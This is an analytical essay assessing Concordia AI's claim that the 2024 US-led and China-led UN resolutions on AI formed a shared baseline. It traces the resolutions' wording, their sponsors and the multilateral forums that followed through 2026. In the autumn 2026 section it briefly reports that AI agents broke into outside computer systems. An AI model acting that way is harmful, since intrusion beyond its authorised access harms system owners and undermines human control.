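# Concordia AI's reading of the US-led and China-led UN resolutions on AI of 2024

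## The two resolutions and what Concordia AI said about them

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted two resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), which passed on 21 March. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311), which passed on 1 July. Capacity-building here means helping developing countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions they need to make and use AI. Although the two countries are rivals in AI, each co-sponsored the other's resolution.

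Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, read the resolutions as a modest baseline that every country accepts and that governments could build on. Whether it was right depends partly on how much a General Assembly resolution can show about the states that supported it, and partly on what Concordia AI claimed, which changed somewhat from one publication to the next.

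### How a General Assembly resolution works

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss nearly anything and make recommendations to its members. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a UN guide for organisers of model conferences, explains that Assembly resolutions do not legally bind anyone and that only Security Council resolutions can. A state that ignores either AI resolution therefore breaks no law. A resolution's weight comes from how many governments support it, so delegations spend hours on single words and try hard to avoid a vote.

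One government, the main sponsor, usually writes the draft, discusses it with others and invites them to put their names to it as co-sponsors. Under the UN's *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*, states that sign up on an online portal before submission appear on the printed draft. Others can join until adoption, the last of them by pressing a button at their seats in the hall, and the Secretariat lists these names in an addendum. After adoption, nobody can add or withdraw a name. In another part of its guide, *Action Phase*, the UN describes co-sponsorship as giving a resolution "strong support". Co-sponsoring is a deliberate act, but a co-sponsor takes on no duty and may have had no hand in the drafting.

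The General Assembly adopted both AI resolutions without a vote, which is weaker evidence of support because it means only that no state asked for one. The United Nations warns that consensus "is not the same thing as being unanimous". A government can let a text pass, keep its reservations and explain them to the meeting. Some governments go along because they have no strong view, and others because they would rather not oppose a large majority. About 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, so it was not unusual that these two did. Still, any state can force a vote, and neither the United States nor China did, so each found the other's text at least tolerable.

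In a presentation for delegates, the United Nations (2018) described a resolution as essentially one long sentence. An unnumbered preamble gives the Assembly's reasons and concerns, and numbered operative paragraphs then set out what it resolves, urges or requests. Operative verbs range from "notes" to "demands", so the mention of a topic shows little about how strongly the Assembly acted on it. UN editors also told delegates that negotiators sometimes use "constructive ambiguity" to reach agreement on a sensitive passage, which means two governments can accept the same sentence but interpret it differently. The editors said they preserve this intended vagueness in all six official languages.

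### Concordia AI and its readers

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a certified social enterprise that says it is the only one in China focused on AI safety and governance. In *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its English-language newsletter, it described its work as giving expert advice, supporting AI safety communities in China and promoting international cooperation. It focuses mainly on frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable systems, such as their misuse for biological weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control over them. It does not cover military uses of AI.

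Concordia AI writes mostly for readers outside China. Its main report shares a title with the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, in which Wendell Wallach interviewed Tse on 9 May 2024. Wallach asked whether the organisation had always aimed the report at an international audience, in the hope of encouraging more cooperation. Tse agreed and called this "the core aim". Tse said that Chinese specialists follow European regulation and the work of American laboratories daily, while their counterparts abroad often know very little about what happens in China.

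Working from Beijing helps Concordia AI with this job, because its staff read the Chinese documents, know many of the people who write them and attend their meetings. The same closeness calls for some caution, since an organisation in this position probably chooses its words about the Chinese government with care. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI stated that it has no affiliation with any government or political group and takes no money from one. It also disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of this business was related to the report. It listed among its achievements a post as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee, according to the same report. It has since co-written a risk management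 framework with Shanghai AI Lab, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* records, and Tse has described that laboratory as government-backed.

Concordia AI's mission may bias its judgement more than its location does. In 2023, while British officials and experts were debating whether to invite China to the first global AI safety summit, Concordia AI argued publicly that they should. It wants China and the West to cooperate, and any finding that they can also suggests that its own work is worthwhile. But it does not flatter the Chinese government. In the May 2024 report, it observed that top leaders were promoting faster AI development and stronger security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. Concordia AI is a good source on what Chinese officials have said and signed, but its optimism about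 where this leads needs outside evidence.

### From the March resolution to the review of 2024

Concordia AI discussed the March resolution in *AI Safety in China #13* (April 2024). Its heading used the phrase "unanimous global agreement", which overstates what consensus means by the UN's own definition. The analysis below the heading was more careful. Concordia AI noted that the first four sections (operative paragraphs) deal with issues such as digital divides and access for developing countries, that provisions relevant to frontier AI safety come in the sixth, and that the text was non-binding. It concluded that there was "room for China, Western countries, and other Global South nations" to negotiate agreement on AI development and safety. (The word "other" counts China as part of the Global South, as Beijing does.) It also concluded that the resolution represented a "minimum level of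 agreement" already shared by "all countries", and that any later efforts on AI governance would have to build on it.

More than 120 states joined the United States in sponsoring the text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The phrase "all countries" also includes about seventy states that agreed only by not asking for a vote.

In the 9 May interview with the Carnegie Council, Tse instead cited the resolution as one of several recent events that together showed that international cooperation on AI safety "is possible", including between China and the United States. The others were China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration, its support for an international scientific report on AI safety, the agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden to start talks on AI, and joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. Tse's claim would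 hold even if the resolution itself contained very little.

In the report, which came out five days later, Concordia AI called China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration and its support for the March resolution "important multilateral signals" that demonstrated "points of common ground on certain AI safety and governance issues". It repeated its April sentence about a minimum level of agreement, but instead of saying that governments would need to build upon this minimum, it now said that the minimum "can serve as the foundation for pursuing further cooperation". The new wording puts less stress on how little the states had agreed and more on how useful that agreement might be. Concordia AI also reported that China had revealed in April a plan to introduce its own resolution on AI development, though no specifics were available yet. Everything Concordia AI had written about a shared minimum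 by then was therefore about the US-led resolution only.

In the report's best-known line on international governance, from the executive summary, Concordia AI wrote of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers" compared with early 2023. Concordia AI gave three grounds for this claim, and the UN resolution is not among them.

One ground was the Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other states signed at the British summit in November 2023. The signatories called for "an inclusive global dialogue" and for continued research on frontier AI safety. Another was a joint statement on AI and global governance that China and France issued on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit. The two governments spoke well of the Bletchley Declaration and noted that China was willing to help prepare France's 2025 summit. The last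 was the planned US-China dialogue on AI. Its first session took place in Geneva, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), on the day the report came out.

This is weak evidence for a claim about the two largest powers. The United States was not part of the French statement, and the dialogue was still only an agreement to talk at the time of writing. Concordia AI described its details as "sparse" and saw only "hints" that frontier AI safety would be on the agenda. That leaves the Bletchley Declaration as the only safety text that both governments had accepted. According to Concordia AI's own newsletter, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley, gave a speech on AI governance in Beijing three days after the March resolution passed. He cited the UN resolution among China's positions but apparently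 did not mention the Bletchley Declaration, which Concordia AI thought might reflect a general Chinese preference for UN-led forums. The convergence claim relies on the Declaration and omits the resolution that Wu cited.

Concordia AI did not explain why it left the resolution out of that line. A likely reason is that the line is about safety, while much of the March resolution is about development. Accepting a resolution also differs from convergence, which means that positions move closer over time. Two governments can accept the same text without either having changed its position.

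Concordia AI discussed the two resolutions together in *AI Safety in China* (2025), its review of 2024, published in January 2025. It wrote that their passage "has created a baseline global common understanding". The review briefly summarises each text, notes that each power co-sponsored the other's, and reports that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, stressed how the two complement each other and praised the "positive role" of the United States. In April 2024 Concordia AI had written that the US-led resolution *represented* a level of agreement that already existed. Saying that adoption *created* an understanding is a larger claim about what resolutions do, though an understanding is weaker than an agreement, since states can share an understanding without having agreed to anything. Concordia AI did not repeat the word "convergence" in its account of the two governments, and it was guarded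 about the year ahead, writing that how much forums such as the G20 could achieve would "crucially depend", among other things, on American participation.

Concordia AI's summary of Fu's remarks is selective. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that Fu also "strongly criticized" a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, but Concordia AI did not mention this. Others saw mostly rivalry in the same event. Bloomberg (2024) called the July resolution "largely symbolic" and the latest round in "a tug of war between Beijing and Washington". Concordia AI has also recognized this competitive side. Elsewhere in the January review, it placed the July resolution in China's campaign to build AI ties with developing countries, and in *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) it described that campaign as a push for leadership, in contrast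 to what China regards as American "tech protectionism". A resolution can set a common baseline and also be a competitive move, but it is weaker evidence of shared views to the extent that it is competitive.

### Four claims to test

Concordia AI's statements contain four claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Governments may share a minimum of agreement and never build on it. They may also negotiate common texts for years while their views on safety diverge.

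- A shared minimum on AI governance exists. The wording of the two resolutions can settle most of this, in particular whether the safety provisions commit states to anything recognisable, and whether the July resolution adds to the minimum or only restates the part about development.
- The United States and China can negotiate such a minimum. For this it matters how the texts came about and when each country signed the other's. A government that bargained over a draft has shown more than one that added its name at the end.
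- The minimum can be built upon. Taken literally this is nearly impossible to refute, because a foundation that nobody uses is still a foundation. The useful test is whether the two governments did build on it in later multilateral forums.
- The major powers' views on AI safety are converging. Concordia AI made this claim in May 2024 on grounds other than the UN resolutions, so the resolutions can neither carry it nor sink it. Only the conduct of the two governments over the following years can.

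## What the texts and their sponsors show

The two resolutions agree on much about development but very little about safety. Both apply only to civilian AI. In both, the General Assembly resolves to bridge "digital divides" between and within countries, insists on respect for human rights, and wants the makers of large language models to consider multilingual training data. Both also endorse technology transfer to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms". Because that phrase lets the owner of a technology refuse, neither text obliges anyone to hand over chips or models.

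The July resolution's preamble reaffirms the March resolution by number (78/265) and repeats its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", along with most of the definition. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an article published for the American Society of International Law, traced the phrase to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Eight months after the order, the phrase appeared in a Chinese-led draft whose sponsors included Cuba, Iran and Venezuela.

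The China-led July resolution borrows the US-led March resolution's definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems, but drops the requirements that they be "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible". The July text does not mention privacy at all.

The table compares the main provisions. Numbers refer to operative paragraphs.

| Subject | March resolution | July resolution |
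|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 5: states should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | 2 and 3: general respect for human rights |
| Testing before deployment | 6(b) | None |
| Reporting of flaws and misuse by users and third parties | 6(c) | None |
| Watermarks and labels for AI-generated content | 6(g) | None |
| Malicious use | Preamble; "misuse" also in 6(c) and 6(h) | Preamble only |
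| Loss of control, catastrophic risk | None | None |
| Open-source AI | 6(o) | Preamble and 7 |
| Non-discriminatory business environment | 9: "recognizes the need" for collaboration to promote it | 6: "calls upon" the international community to provide it |
| Role of the UN | 13: helping to reach global consensus on safe AI | 12: coordinating development cooperation |
| Report by the Secretary-General | None | 15 |

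### How much of this is about safety

Nearly all the safety content is in paragraph 6 of the March resolution, which has 17 sub-paragraphs. One encourages governments to support testing AI systems and mitigating their risks before deployment. Another favours channels for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. Others cover risk monitoring, physical security and the security of AI systems. Sub-paragraph (n) asks organisations to share what they learn about risks, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems", which is as close as either resolution comes to mentioning frontier AI.

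People who work on AI safety would recognise most of this list as standard practice, but it commits governments to very little. The paragraph opens with the verb "encourages", and its qualifications include "where appropriate", national priorities, and each state's "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". It doesn't define an adequate test or specify which systems need one. Almost any government with an AI policy could say that it already complies.

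Paragraph 5 is stronger. It "calls upon" all states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The same article on the March resolution describes Chinese rules of 2023 that forbid generative AI to produce content inciting "subversion of state power", which is hard to reconcile with free expression. China could still sponsor the paragraph without expecting to change anything, because the resolution appoints no outside body to judge AI systems and each government judges its own.

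Neither text mentions loss of human control, catastrophic risk, or the misuse of AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. The March resolution does promote "human oversight" in 6(k), but this is about letting people affected by automated decisions get them reviewed or obtain redress, not about keeping control of a powerful system.

American officials did raise the larger dangers at the time. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the US representative noted the "many existential challenges" of AI in a speech introducing the March draft. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" in a press statement welcoming the adoption. China's sponsorship covered only the resolution, so it is no evidence that China agreed with either official about severe risks.

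The July resolution also does not call for safeguards against malicious use, and none of its operative paragraphs addresses the subject. The word "malicious" occurs once, in the preamble, where the Assembly recognises that improper or malicious uses, "such as without adequate safeguards", "could pose potential risks and challenges". The March preamble states more firmly that such uses "pose risks" and lists them, from discrimination to "compound threats from malicious actors". Concordia AI correctly wrote in its review of 2024 that the July resolution proposed measures for capacity-building.

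There is therefore a shared minimum on AI governance, and it includes some safety practice in general terms. All of the specific safety practice comes from the March text. The July resolution supports it only indirectly, by reaffirming the March text, and otherwise develops the part about helping poorer countries.

### What the July resolution adds

The United States had accepted the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" before China gave it prominence. It appears in paragraph 9 of the US-led March resolution, where it is easy to miss in a long passage about competition and small businesses. The China-led July resolution gave it a separate paragraph and a stronger verb, and several news reports on that resolution quoted it.

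One line in the July preamble has no counterpart in the March resolution. The Assembly notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law "could hinder the development and innovation of artificial intelligence", but does not say which actions. A government that considers American technology restrictions unlawful can read the line as a criticism of them, while the United States can still support it because it considers the restrictions lawful. This looks like the "constructive ambiguity" that UN editors describe.

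The China-led resolution describes a more modest role for the UN than China's account of it suggests. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that Beijing wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance, ABC News reported. Paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN, but in "international development cooperation". On AI, the preamble recognises only that the UN system has "an important role" in capacity-building. The US-led resolution arguably gives the UN a larger role, since in paragraph 13 the Assembly acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI.

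The most concrete item in either text is a request in the last paragraph of the July resolution. The Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session, which began in September 2025, on the difficulties developing countries face in AI capacity-building, and to recommend solutions. It provides no new money for the report, which is to be prepared "within existing resources", and does not ask for it to cover safety.

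### Who sponsored the texts, and when

The sponsor lists show how far support spread between each resolution's draft and its adoption. The table counts each state once, because the UN General Assembly's records repeat a few names.

| | March resolution | July resolution | States on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors on the printed draft | 55 | 28 | 4 |
| Sponsors at adoption | 123 | 143 | 104 |

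Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia initially sponsored both drafts. The sponsors of the US-led draft, dated 11 March, included the United States, most of Western Europe, Japan and a number of developing countries, but not China. Those of the China-led draft, dated 25 June, included China, Cuba, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and many African and Asian states, but not the United States. By the time the resolutions were adopted, 104 states had sponsored both, including China and the United States.

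Of the 55 states that sponsored the US-led draft in March, 51 eventually sponsored the Chinese-led text as well. Of the 28 that sponsored the Chinese-led draft in July, only 13 had sponsored the US-led one. Russia appears only on the July list, and India only on the March list. American allies were more willing to sign China's text than many of China's first supporters had been to sign the American one. The most likely reason is that the July text places lighter demands on governments, although some states may have been unwilling to join a US initiative.

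The July list also strengthens the case for a shared minimum. Thirty-nine states that had not sponsored the March resolution, including Russia and Iran, sponsored a text that reaffirms it. Together with the 123 original sponsors, this means 162 of the UN's 193 members have sponsored either the March resolution or its reaffirmation. The other 31 agreed only by not asking for a vote. The reaffirmation is weak support, however, because it is one item in a preamble that reaffirms several other resolutions.

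China and the United States each joined the other's resolution late. China was not among the states in EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which the United States and other supporters issued on 14 March and the EU's diplomatic service published. It must have joined in the last week before the adoption, and Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) says that it did so "at the last minute". The United States joined the China-led July resolution in the six days between the printed draft and the adoption. The wording did not change in those six days, and in March, too, the Assembly adopted the document that the sponsors had submitted before China joined.

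The negotiations suggest that China had some part in writing the March resolution, although it signed after the text was finished. The White House said the resolution took "nearly four months and countless hours of negotiations". According to Axios' *Scoop*, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, had worked since December to win China's support, and American diplomats had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries, for example, obtained language on AI's threat to jobs. Axios does not report what China asked for. China could plausibly have asked for the business-environment phrase, given how it later used it, but the printed draft does not show who proposed the phrase.

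For the July text, Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports four rounds of consultations among member states. An updated version of the wire story that ABC News carried quotes Nate Evans, spokesman for the US mission to the UN, as saying that American diplomats had worked "diligently and in good faith" with other countries to strengthen the text. Evans said they had secured points on human rights, digital inclusion and sustainable development. All three are in the resolution, but it is unclear whether they would have been included anyway, because China had already accepted most of that language in March.

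The two governments' sponsorship of both resolutions is reasonable evidence that they could agree on a text through the UN's normal process, but weaker evidence that they could bargain over something difficult. Each signed after the wording was settled and could see that it required nothing of them. Refusing might well have done them more harm than signing. Both resolutions offer help to developing countries, whose support both governments wanted, and a government that did not sponsor them would have stood apart from more than a hundred other states.

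### Two accounts of how the texts relate

Fu called the resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as dealing with capacity-building. Evans, speaking for the US, gave China less credit, saying that negotiators had shaped its July resolution to "further the vision and approach the US set out in March".

The wording partly supports Evans, since the July resolution reaffirms the March one and adopts its main definition. But Fu's account fits what the Assembly chose to keep. The July resolution drops all of the March provisions on testing, incident reporting and privacy, and a close follow-up would have kept at least some of them. Both diplomats gave their own governments the leading role when describing the same paragraphs.

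The United States and China disagreed more seriously about what the shared words require. At a press appearance after the adoption, Fu criticised a US Treasury rule, proposed ten days earlier, on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Arab News' *China says US targeting of AI not helpful to healthy development* (2024) reported the criticism alongside the resolution's call for a non-discriminatory business environment. Fu said the American measures do not foster an inclusive business environment and would "divide the world" over AI standards and rules, and urged Washington to reverse them. The United States had just co-sponsored the resolution's call and evidently saw no conflict with its own proposal.

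In the same appearance, Fu said that China looked forward to "intensifying our cooperation with the United States" on AI. The two remarks are compatible if cooperation means joint work in the UN and the criticism is about trade and investment. Still, the agreed sentence had settled little, since one sponsor was already accusing another of acting against it on the day it was adopted.

### How others read the resolutions in 2024

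Others besides Concordia AI treated the texts as a starting point. In March 2024 the White House said the world now had "a baseline set of principles" to guide its next steps. Concordia AI used much the same term ten months later for the two resolutions together. Axios thought China's signature "hints at further cooperation on AI safety". A group of civil society organisations also welcomed the March text. In ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, they argued that people far from the UN benefit when states clarify how international law applies to new technologies. On that view, a non-binding text is useful because outsiders can quote it back to governments.

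Journalists tended to treat the resolutions as diplomatic wins for one country or the other. Axios called China's co-sponsorship in March a "rare diplomatic victory" for the United States. In July, Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* called the adoption without a vote "a diplomatic win for Beijing". Bloomberg went furthest, arguing that the July resolution mattered mainly for the US-China rivalry, in which both countries were "jockeying to write the rules for AI governance" and trying to portray each other as a destabilising force.

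Rivalry explains why China wanted its own resolution three months after the first, and it fits the competing claims of Fu and Evans. It explains the sponsorship less well. If the resolutions were only moves in a contest, one would expect each side to refuse to sponsor the other's text, or at least to make it harder to pass. Instead, each sponsored the other's, and judging by the text, China was content to reaffirm a resolution that its rival had led. The desire to look helpful to developing countries, itself a form of competition, accounts for much of this. But it still produced a common text, and Concordia AI's claim about a minimum of agreement does not depend on why the two sides agreed.

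The legal reading poses a more serious difficulty for Concordia AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* credits the March text with unusually broad support and with connecting AI to sustainable development, but also notes that it creates no rules, starts no treaty process and proposes no form of international AI governance. The July resolution, which the article mentions as a "follow-up", at least gave the Secretary-General an assignment, but nobody received a comparable one on safety. To build on the provisions about testing and incident reporting, governments would have to make a separate decision in another forum.

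## What the two governments did in multilateral forums afterwards

In the two years after the resolutions, the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing AI governance, while China started several programmes to help developing countries. The United States let the UN create both bodies in 2025 and then opposed them. Governments built on the 2024 texts, as Concordia AI had said they could, but increasingly without the United States, whose agreement with China had made those texts notable.

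### China's follow-up to its own resolution

On 23 September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, China offered developing countries cooperation on research and applications, exchange programmes, AI literacy and data resources. It also backed "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" and proposed joint risk assessments. This went slightly further than the July resolution, which has no provision on testing AI systems.

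In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, an informal club of states at the UN. Concordia AI reported that more than 70 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the group's second meeting, on 6 May 2025. China and Zambia had surveyed UN members on what they wanted from it and planned regular policy exchanges.

A week later, the Chinese foreign ministry brought 37 people from 35 developing countries to Tsinghua University in Beijing for a six-day workshop. It had held a similar one in Shanghai the previous September. The workshops are a real but small start, and Concordia AI itself found details of implementation "sparse".

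China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, takes a harsher view, arguing that China uses frameworks at the UN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization to export its AI products and its model of governance. A country can get useful training and also become a customer. Either way, China treated its resolution as the start of a programme, which is more than most sponsors of Assembly resolutions do.

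The one task that the July resolution gave the UN, a report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties of developing countries, had less visible effect. The report was due in the Assembly session that began in September 2025. When delegates debated AI during that session, in February 2026, China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, both spoke about these difficulties, but the report does not appear in the UN's account of the debate.

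### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN's new institutions came from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that governments adopted at the September 2024 summit. The Compact included a commitment to hold a global dialogue on AI. The idea of a scientific panel came from an expert body advising the Secretary-General, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre explains. Neither 2024 resolution had asked for a panel or a dialogue, so the resolutions could have contributed at most agreed language and some evidence that a common text was possible.

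On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess AI's risks, opportunities and impacts in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy with each other and with companies, researchers and civil society.

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus. The United States could have forced a vote but chose not to. At the same meeting, the American delegate called for a vote on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

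Seven months into President Trump's second term, the United States and China still accepted a common UN text on AI, and unlike the 2024 resolutions, this one set up institutions. This is the best single piece of evidence for Concordia AI's claim that the minimum could be built upon. Agreement took some bargaining, and the Group of 77 and China said they had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned the others not to mistake this for giving up on capacity-building.

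### The United States turns against UN governance of AI

The August consensus was already inconsistent with the rest of American policy. In February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, France and India hosted an AI summit in Paris. China was among more than 60 signatories of the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not sign. The statement was mostly about AI development, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted, so American reluctance went beyond safety rules. The two 2024 resolutions had overlapped most on development.

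Concordia AI concluded that the Paris summit had "failed to achieve concrete safety protocols" like those agreed at earlier summits and that its outcome showed how hard it was to reach global consensus. Chinese engagement was rising while American engagement fell, and Concordia AI pointed out that China had sent a vice premier to Paris after sending only a vice minister to Bletchley in 2023.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies one of its aims. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI. He said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the same meeting, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for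 a global consensus on AI governance and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Ma endorsed the new panel and Dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Taken literally, Kratsios's statement does not contradict the 2024 resolutions or even resolution 79/325, because none of them gives an international body control over anything. The panel only publishes assessments. But the United States soon made clear that it also objected to the panel.

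On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members. Less than six months earlier, the United States had allowed the Assembly to create the panel and the Dialogue. The American delegate now asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported.

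The vote shows an isolated United States rather than a world divided into two camps. US allies sided with China, though their priorities differed. The European Union and the states that joined its statement stressed the panel's scientific independence, while China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The total also needs careful interpretation because 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

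### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States took part, but only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Attending a forum is a weak form of support, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the UN should not hold one.

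The United States had lost its enthusiasm for the process by then, but one of the four themes in Geneva was still "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the phrase that the two 2024 resolutions share.

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So governments have been keener to build on the development half of the 2024 minimum than on the other half.

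The panel gave more attention to safety. In its first report, it found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

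That leaves the policy to the Dialogue, which has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Participants in a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were fairly positive about the Geneva talks, and several saw them as a rare chance for developing countries to shape the agenda. Others found them abstract. In September the Center on International Cooperation judged in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that governments and companies still did not agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

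### New groups outside the UN

China also created the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that conference called the details and timelines "still vague". The organisation launched a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system.

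This fits awkwardly with China's stated preference for the UN, though Chinese officials say the two are compatible. Ma told the UN in 2025 that the organisation could complement the UN's work, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Two weeks after the launch, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China would cooperate with other countries on AI governance through the "broad platform" of the UN, according to the state-run China Daily (2026).

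The July 2024 resolution had 143 sponsors by the time it passed, while 29 states founded the new organisation. More may join later, but the gap suggests that sponsoring the resolution required little commitment.

In June 2026 the United States held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica as a result of the summit, and in July it also became a founding member of China's organisation.

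Some common texts still appeared. In late 2025 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both countries, produced an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. It is mainly about development and briefly mentions security and trustworthiness, much like the 2024 resolutions. However, Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit.

### Autumn 2026

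On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Kratsios told the Council that talks between governments must not "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as answering "from opposite positions".

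That same month, Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries that called for mandatory testing of frontier AI systems before deployment and raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), the United States, China and Britain all declined to sign. The United States and China had both sponsored the March resolution, which encourages such testing. If Mills is right, neither was ready to make it compulsory, and China's support for a strong UN role has limits that the 2024 texts did not reveal.

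In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted on a new AI resolution. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft, but the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mills suggests that the consensus of March 2024 "has since fractured".

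But Russia wrote the draft, which makes the vote a poor test of that consensus. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. China was not a co-sponsor, and the vote totals alone do not show how it voted. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue. The European Union had welcomed the panel in February, so it is unlikely to have objected to that part. It more likely objected to the sponsor or to something else in the text.

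One line in the draft, on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, closely follows the US-led resolution of March 2024. 123 states had sponsored that resolution, but the draft split the committee, so agreed language evidently does not guarantee agreement when a different government proposes it.

### How Concordia AI's account changed

The claim about a baseline in Concordia AI's January 2025 review does not appear in the newsletters that dealt most directly with the UN. Issue 17, from autumn 2024, reported China's action plan without mentioning either resolution. Issue 21, from spring 2025, mentioned the July resolution once, as the first in a series of Chinese moves to lead on capacity-building. Issue 23, from late 2025, contrasted China's preference for a central UN role with Kratsios's rejection of it, but also mentioned neither resolution.

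Concordia AI first described the July resolution as part of a global understanding, and later as a step in Chinese diplomacy. Both descriptions can be true, but the second leaves out any common ground with the United States. Concordia AI continued to report Chinese interest in the UN. *AI Safety in China #24*, for instance, covered a proposal for a UN-centred framework by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts.

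Concordia AI's attention seems to have moved in 2026 to direct talks between the two governments. Of the posts it listed from May to October, four refer to those talks in their titles or subtitles, and none mentions the UN there. Headlines are only a rough guide to contents, but these are consistent with the two governments' use of direct talks at the time.

### Whether the American turn counts against the 2024 reading

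In Concordia AI's defence, it described what governments had agreed in 2024, and a later election in one country cannot make that description false. It also gave a timely warning in January 2025, after Trump had won the election, that progress in international forums would depend on American participation. Most countries did continue the work. The panel exists, the Dialogue has met, and America's closest allies voted for the panel alongside China.

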